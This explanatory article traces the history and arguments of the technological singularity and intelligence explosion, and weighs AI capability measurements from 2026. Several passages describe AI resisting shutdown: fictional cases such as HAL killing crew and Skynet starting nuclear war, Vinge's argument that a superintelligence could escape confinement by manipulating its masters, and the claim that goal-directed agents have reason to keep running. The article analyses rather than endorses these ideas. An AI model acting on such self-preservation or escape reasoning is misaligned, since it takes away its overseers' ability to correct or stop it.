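# The technological singularity and the claim that a superior AI would defend itself

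## What is the technological singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave it its present name in the early 1980s. Writers often add a logically independent claim, that such an AI would protect itself from the people who could switch it off. That claim is older than the electronic computer, and for most of its history people encountered it in novels, plays and films.

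### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers) trained to predict the next piece of text in enormous amounts of writing. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions, writes programs and works through problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and running it in a loop, in which it takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action until it finishes the task or someone stops it. An AI system could defend itself only if it had some way to act, such as these tools.

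Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither has an agreed test, but a chess program that beats every human player meets neither definition because it excels at only one thing. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. An intelligence explosion would occur if that loop sped up enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

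### From a remembered conversation to a date in 2045

The earliest known mention of a "singularity" in technology is second-hand. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanisław Ulam wrote a memoir of him for a mathematical journal, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He describes the conversation in a single sentence, in a passage mostly about von Neumann's character and talk. Ulam does not date the conversation or mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann had worked on computers and had begun a theory of automata.

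"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of simply growing without limit, so you can't tell from its approach where it is heading. Nobody can now say whether either man meant the analogy that exactly, but it suits a remark about the limits of foresight.

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if people could build thinking machines. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. He put no date on any of this, and he did not describe machines designing better machines in this passage.

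That step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

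The famous version of the idea comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

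The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, and by then Good's attitude had changed. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes finding a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. Barrat reports that Good now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He adds that Good never used the word "singularity".

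Vinge gave the word its present use. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, Vinge predicted that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the result to the centre of a black hole, where nobody outside can see what happens. He was partly describing a problem for science-fiction writers. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

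Ten years later, Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

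The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that this basis was shaky. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 expected hardware as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years, but some suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might have been as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never come. Vinge raised the doubt again in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

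The thirty years Vinge gave in his abstract ended in March 2023, and his wider window runs to the end of 2030. As of autumn 2026, the evidence does not settle whether he was right. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but that OpenAI's GPT-6, one of the most capable systems, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

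Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated exponential trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024, and neither has arrived yet. Unlike Vinge, who thought all our models would have to be discarded at the singularity, Kurzweil extends his trends past it and describes life afterward.

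### Four meanings of one word

Kurzweil's two dates lie sixteen years apart, which means that for him an AI that matches a human is not yet the singularity. For Vinge in 1993 the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence was the whole event. People who argue about "the singularity" often have different things in mind, and at least four are in circulation:

- A crossing of human level. Vinge wrote that superhumanity was, for him, the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. This sense compares machines with people, and by itself it implies nothing about speed.
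- An intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers notes that people now often use "singularity" for exactly this (Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes Good's argument as the basic one). The sense concerns the pace of AI progress. A machine could pass human level and then improve slowly, because each further gain was harder to find, and there would be no explosion.
- A limit on prediction. This is the sense of Ulam's sentence and of the black hole in *Omni*. It is as much about the people doing the predicting as about the machines, so it is a matter of degree, and rapid change of any kind might bring it about.
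- A mathematical infinity. If some measure of progress doubled in a year, again in six months, again in three, and so on, it would pass through infinitely many doublings within two years. An equation can do that, but a physical quantity presumably cannot.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in its mathematical sense, for infinite growth in finite time. It cautions that frictions in real, finite systems usually slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. If correct, this rules out literally infinite growth but nothing else on the list, because an S-curve can still be very steep in the middle and level off far above human ability.

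The newer term "intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning, as two papers from September 2026 show. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

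Suppose that AI progress ran ten times faster than today for one year and then levelled off. That would be a large intelligence explosion by Chan's definition, but not an explosion by Cunningham's. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact about that year and still disagree about whether there had been an explosion. They knew of each other's work, since each paper cites the other and thanks its lead author for comments.

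Other papers from the same year define these terms differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a sustained acceleration and uses "technological singularity" only when the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time, though in its model the same conditions produce both. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the singularity as a hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

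People use the word even more loosely in public statements. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but that he saw one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Clark and 21 others wrote the Chan paper, which says that productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion. Unless he changed his mind within a few weeks, he must think that a singularity can begin before an intelligence explosion does. These announcements can't confirm Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecast until the speakers specify which event has happened.

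### Machines that defend themselves, in stories and in arguments

The idea that machines might withstand their makers goes back at least to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's traveller finds a country that has destroyed almost every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and reads the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise applies Darwin's ideas to machines, arguing that they develop much faster than animals and that people already spend their lives tending them. In Butler's account, human dependence protects the machines, since a society that gave them all up at once would ruin itself. Readers have never been sure how much of the argument Butler meant, but Turing named *Erewhon* when he told his Manchester audience to expect the machines to take control.

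In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers from synthetic living matter, and one of its scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The robots revolt and kill every human but one. Fear of being switched off has little to do with the revolt. The robots' survival becomes a problem only after they have won, when they learn that the formula for making more of them has been burned.

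The robots in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" are built to follow his Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence as long as this does not conflict with protecting humans or obeying their orders. One robot on Mercury has an unusually strong Third Law because it was expensive to build. When its owners give it a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous spot, its drive to obey and its drive to protect itself balance, and it runs in circles round the pool. Asimov's robots protect themselves because the manufacturer wanted to protect its investment, and they would let a human turn them off if ordered to.

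Films have portrayed more hostile machines. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 lip-reads two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it. It kills one of them and three sleeping crew members, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. HAL resists because it has a job to finish and cannot finish it while disconnected, a reason that does not depend on any love of life. These stories show what people have feared and illustrate different reasons a machine might resist, but because screenwriters chose those reasons, they are not evidence of what a real machine would do.

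The idea that a superior AI would defend itself is much less developed in the early arguments than in the films. In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that writers who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. Good left open whether the machine would be docile. He did not argue that it would fight back, only that everything depends on its not doing so. His remedy is strange, since the machine itself has to explain how to control it.

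Vinge went further than Good, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also disputed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could use superhuman devices safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that the prisoner, over some years of the prisoner's own time, could work a way out into "helpful advice" to the masters. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so rivals would build the unrestricted one.

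These arguments are serious, and the one about competition is still convincing. But they concern whether people could contain a superior machine that was trying to escape, and Vinge does not explain why a machine would try. The prisoner in the house is a human being, who wants to be free for human reasons. Later writers offered an explanation close to HAL's, that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep operating.

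There are two claims to test. The singularity claim is that AI will pass human intelligence and that people will be unable to predict or control the changes that follow. The self-defence claim is that an AI superior to people would act to stop them from switching it off. A singularity could produce machines that accept shutdown. Resistance to shutdown also does not require a singularity, since an AI agent well below human level could resist.

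## Is there a single point at which AI surpasses human intelligence?

There is probably no single point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, because human intelligence consists of many abilities rather than one. AI systems have overtaken people at some of them and trail at others. In November 2026, an AI model helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In the same month, professional testers of AI found that models could not design a single useful test for them. People also disagree about what a scale of intelligence should measure, so even complete information about every machine might not be enough to determine when AI surpassed humans.

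### Ahead in mathematics, behind in judgment

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. A week later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not officially recognised the proof, Inc. Russia reports.

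Claude worked with Alpöge, who had said after university that solving the problem was his dream. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines find things that neither could find alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, it will show that people could prove the theorem without AI.

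Models need less help on problems with known answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-grade mathematics problems. That self-reported score leaves later models almost no room to improve on the test.

AI models have done less well at work that calls for judgment. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring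 philosophical arguments.

AI's abilities are uneven even within one job at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents, working alone, succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi's review of the model, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds that it struggles to work out what the user wanted.

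One likely cause of the gap is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the developers reward the ones that succeed, which is easiest when a computer can check success. A computer can check a proof or a program much more easily than it can check whether a research question was worth asking. If that is the main cause, the gap could last for years. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

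The date when AI surpasses human intelligence depends on the standard chosen. If surpassing people in one important field is enough, it has already happened. If AI has to match people at everything, the date depends on the ability that takes it longest to match. The first AI to meet that standard would probably be far better than people at most other things, so it would not be their equal in the ordinary sense.

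### Skill, or speed of learning?

Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other a hundred. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that they are not equally intelligent. In Chollet's view, as described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so it should be measured as capability per unit of input. The inputs could include training data, computing power and whatever knowledge the designers built in.

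ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, has built a series of tests around this idea. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished a level.

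ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had found that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

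The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, The Next Web included, had compared Astra's 99.9% from the other harness with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump. There is a case for using the other harness to compare a model with people, since human players keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

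With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to separate people from AI. So AI has caught up by one of the few measures based on Chollet's idea. But the measure counts only actions inside the game. If we also counted the vast amount of text and practice that went into Astra beforehand, humans could easily turn out to be more efficient. Chollet's definition specifies what kind of thing to measure, but not which inputs to count or how to weigh one skill against another.

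### Chess ratings and the missing ruler

Ord describes a second problem, which he thinks far fewer people have noticed. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide what number to assign to each one.

Chess shows why. A standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each player a strength *s*, and the odds that player A beats player B are *s*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub>. The familiar Elo rating is a logarithm of that strength:

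Elo = 400 × log₁₀(*s*) + a constant

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. Now imagine a program that starts level with a human champion and gains 100 Elo points every year while the champion stays the same. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of beating the champion | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
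| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the Elo ratings rise linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the share of games won has almost stopped changing. Ord notes that some papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, though they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

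The choice of column does not change the date of the crossing. Every column has the program level with the champion in year 0, because they all rank the two players in the same order. What changes is whether the progress looks steady, explosive or nearly finished. Ord's argument is therefore a bigger problem for claims about the pace of AI than for the claim that it will overtake people. (He also shows that some questions about infinite growth have the same answer on a wide range of scales.)

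General intelligence can't be compared through a direct match, as chess skill can. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores are good evidence that one model is better than another, but they can't show how much better, because a small increase in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any.

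### What an infinite time horizon would mean

With no standard scale for comparing AI and human ability, METR used human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its horizon is about two hours.

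The resulting chart became famous because it rose so fast. In 2026, METR began to run out of tasks. As Ord notes, the longest tasks in its suite took people 16 hours, and METR warned against using the suite to estimate longer horizons. The November update added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

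Work inside companies suggests a much shorter horizon. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put their 50% horizon at a few hours, about a tenth of METR's working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the METR chart badly misleads people about what AI can do, because tasks that a computer can score are tidier than real work. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the human times and the tasks differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of ten unless tidiness matters a great deal. OpenAI's figure is also rising quickly, and was 23% in March.

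Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, the engineering measure of how long a machine runs before failing. In a simple model, an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its 50% horizon is 10 hours, meaning it completes half of all 10-hour tasks, it will complete 93.3% of one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 100 hours it completes 99.3% of them, and with 1,000 hours, 99.93%. Even if the horizon grows without limit, the success rate only approaches 100%.

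A system with an infinite METR horizon would therefore be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the benchmark, however long the task. That would be extremely valuable, but it would not be infinite intelligence, and Ord doubts it would even guarantee human-level intelligence. The system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or having original ideas. Another system could be much more capable, solving harder problems with less computing power.

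### Has AGI already arrived?

Some prominent people think so. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize called Astra's results on its games a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

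Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, adding "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Musk judged AI by the hardest thing it has done and LeCun by an ordinary thing it can't do, so each could accept the other's example without changing his mind. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) uses another criterion. It says the post-human singularity is not here, because human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results.

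Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If superintelligence means greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, METR's results on judgment are enough to refute Musk. The answer is less clear for AGI. If AGI means being about as capable as a person across most cognitive work, a system could fail at quite a lot and still qualify, but under ARC Prize's definition a single skill that people learn faster would disqualify it. Someone could therefore switch from Brockman's view to Knoop's by changing the definition, without learning anything new about Astra.

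Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined, but better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, but the estimate is hard to interpret without knowing what he would count as AGI. Solving the Riemann Hypothesis was about as clearly defined as a target can be, yet some forecasters misjudged what AI could do and expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

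The largest factual question is whether ability in mathematics and programming carries over to work that no computer can check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. AI research needs both kinds of ability, because a computer can measure whether a training method runs faster, but someone has to decide which methods are worth trying.

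## Why would machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion?

Machines that design machines would cause an intelligence explosion if each generation improved the next by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process accelerating. Every machine in a series can be better than the last while the improvements shrink towards nothing, so an explosion doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, although Good thought it almost did. Most of the later debate is about whether the improvements would shrink. The strongest objections limit how far an explosion could go, but few of them rule out a large acceleration.

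### The step Good left out

Good's argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument as far as step 3, and the reasoning also supports the stronger claim that the machine can design one better than itself. If people built the machine, it is at most as good as the best machine people can build, and it can design a better one than that. Its successor can do the same, and so on, unless there is a limit to how good a machine can be.

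The gap is between steps 3 and 4, because Good's premises are compatible with both shrinking and constant percentage gains from one generation to the next. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is as much as 22% more intelligent than the original. If each generation were instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth would be over 100 times as intelligent as the original.

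They are also compatible with a series that takes a thousand years. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a reason to expect a faster one. If the researchers run on the computers they are designing, faster computers mean faster researchers. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine could think faster without thinking any better.

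### From human level to far beyond it

In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say exactly which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
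2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together the premises imply that there will be AI++, and each assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls anything that does stop them, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead, a defeater. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion could therefore be true even if it took forty years to get from AI to AI++, without anything that Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion.

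Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. He wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but sixteen years later people are arguing about whether it has already arrived.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers argues that it will hold if they use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning, which produced today's systems, seems extendible, because developers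 can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. The premise seems most likely to hold in fields like mathematics, where a computer can recognise a better answer than any person has given. It is less certain for judgment, where the developers may not be able to tell when a model has surpassed them.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. As support, he argues that the relatively small gap between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

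In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this example shows very little. He objects that Chalmers took one case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis without much direct evidence.

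But Chalmers notes that the argument needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence, forty-nine generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last, would be enough.

The argument needs only some ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible candidate, and other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with it. This version suits the uneven AI systems of 2026 better, but it also allows programming ability to explode while the judgment to use it well hardly improves. Chalmers calls this kind of failure a correlation obstacle.

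He thinks defeaters are a more serious obstacle, and that the most likely ones are motivational. People might lose interest in building AI+ or actively prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they worked out that successors were against their interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater ones could overcome this reluctance, but perhaps only if it came first, since existing AI+ systems might otherwise be able to stop it.

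### What human evolution suggests

Whether the improvements shrink depends on how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky examines this return on investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

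He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. With an average slightly below 1, it would have died out. The growth was slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had reached 1.0006 alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depended on both how many new neutrons each neutron led to and how long each round took.

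Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by analogy with a chain reaction in uranium, though he doesn't claim that an AI would behave like uranium. If the returns on self-improvement are too low, it dies out in an "intelligence fizzle". If they are just high enough, AI grows steadily, as the world economy does. If they are high and each round of improvement is short, there is an explosion. He expects short rounds because an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

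His main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't.

Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from the size of the brain. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, a mutation that allowed the same thinking with less brain would have led natural selection to favour a smaller brain that needed less food. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the extra energy.

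An AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer, whereas natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. Yudkowsky concludes that if a process without foresight could make steady progress, an intelligent one that uses each improvement to make the next should speed up.

This is decent evidence that evolution met no major obstacle on the way to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what comes after. Yudkowsky himself says that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide rising difficulty, and that a problem may not be as hard for an engineer as it is for evolution, or may be harder. There is also a selection effect, because even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone studying the question must live on one of the rare planets where it did. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans,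 so bigger brains had probably stopped bringing much advantage.

Language makes the comparison with chimpanzees harder to interpret. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but much of that difference comes from people's ability to pass on what they learn through language. If this benefit comes only once, a more intelligent machine could not get it again. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely begun to benefit from this ability. A person needs years to teach a skill, while an AI could copy itself a thousand times with all its skills intact.

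### One project or the whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length. Yudkowsky summarises Hanson's position but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary as fair. On this view, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and this would still be true when some agents were machines. AI would improve mainly because the whole world economy was working on it. As machine labour became cheaper, it would do a larger share of the work and growth would rise gradually.

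Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in a month to a year. At its present growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. He doubts, however, that one project could leave everyone else behind.

In Hanson's model, the machine workers are simulations of scanned human brains, so more computers mean more workers of ordinary human ability. Yudkowsky objects that the model leaves out larger, faster and better-designed minds. He thinks these would matter far more than numbers, just as ten chimpanzees could not replace one human researcher. Hanson replied that he had left them out to build a model, not because he considered them negligible.

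They also disagree about method. Hanson prefers to extrapolate from measured growth, including the speed-up after the invention of farming. Yudkowsky wants a theory of what causes the growth. He recalls asking Kurzweil why one of Kurzweil's charts showed computing power following the same trend even after computers were a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that if engineers produce the trend, vastly better engineers should change it.

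Yudkowsky also complains that people who rely on precedent each choose a different one. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". This criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky admits that his own theory makes only vague predictions, because nobody knows how to measure most of the quantities in it.

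The early gains from AI that can do AI research may go to a handful of companies, an outcome more concentrated than Hanson's economy but less so than Yudkowsky's single project. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them was that a release would help competitors.

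### Objections to any acceleration

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of nobody who had defended an intelligence fizzle seriously and at length. Chollet came close in 2017 with his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that billions of human brains have come and gone without one of them designing an intelligence greater than itself. That is true, but past failure doesn't show that something is impossible, since nobody had built a working aeroplane by 1900 either. The limits of a single brain also matter little, because large teams with powerful computers build AI.

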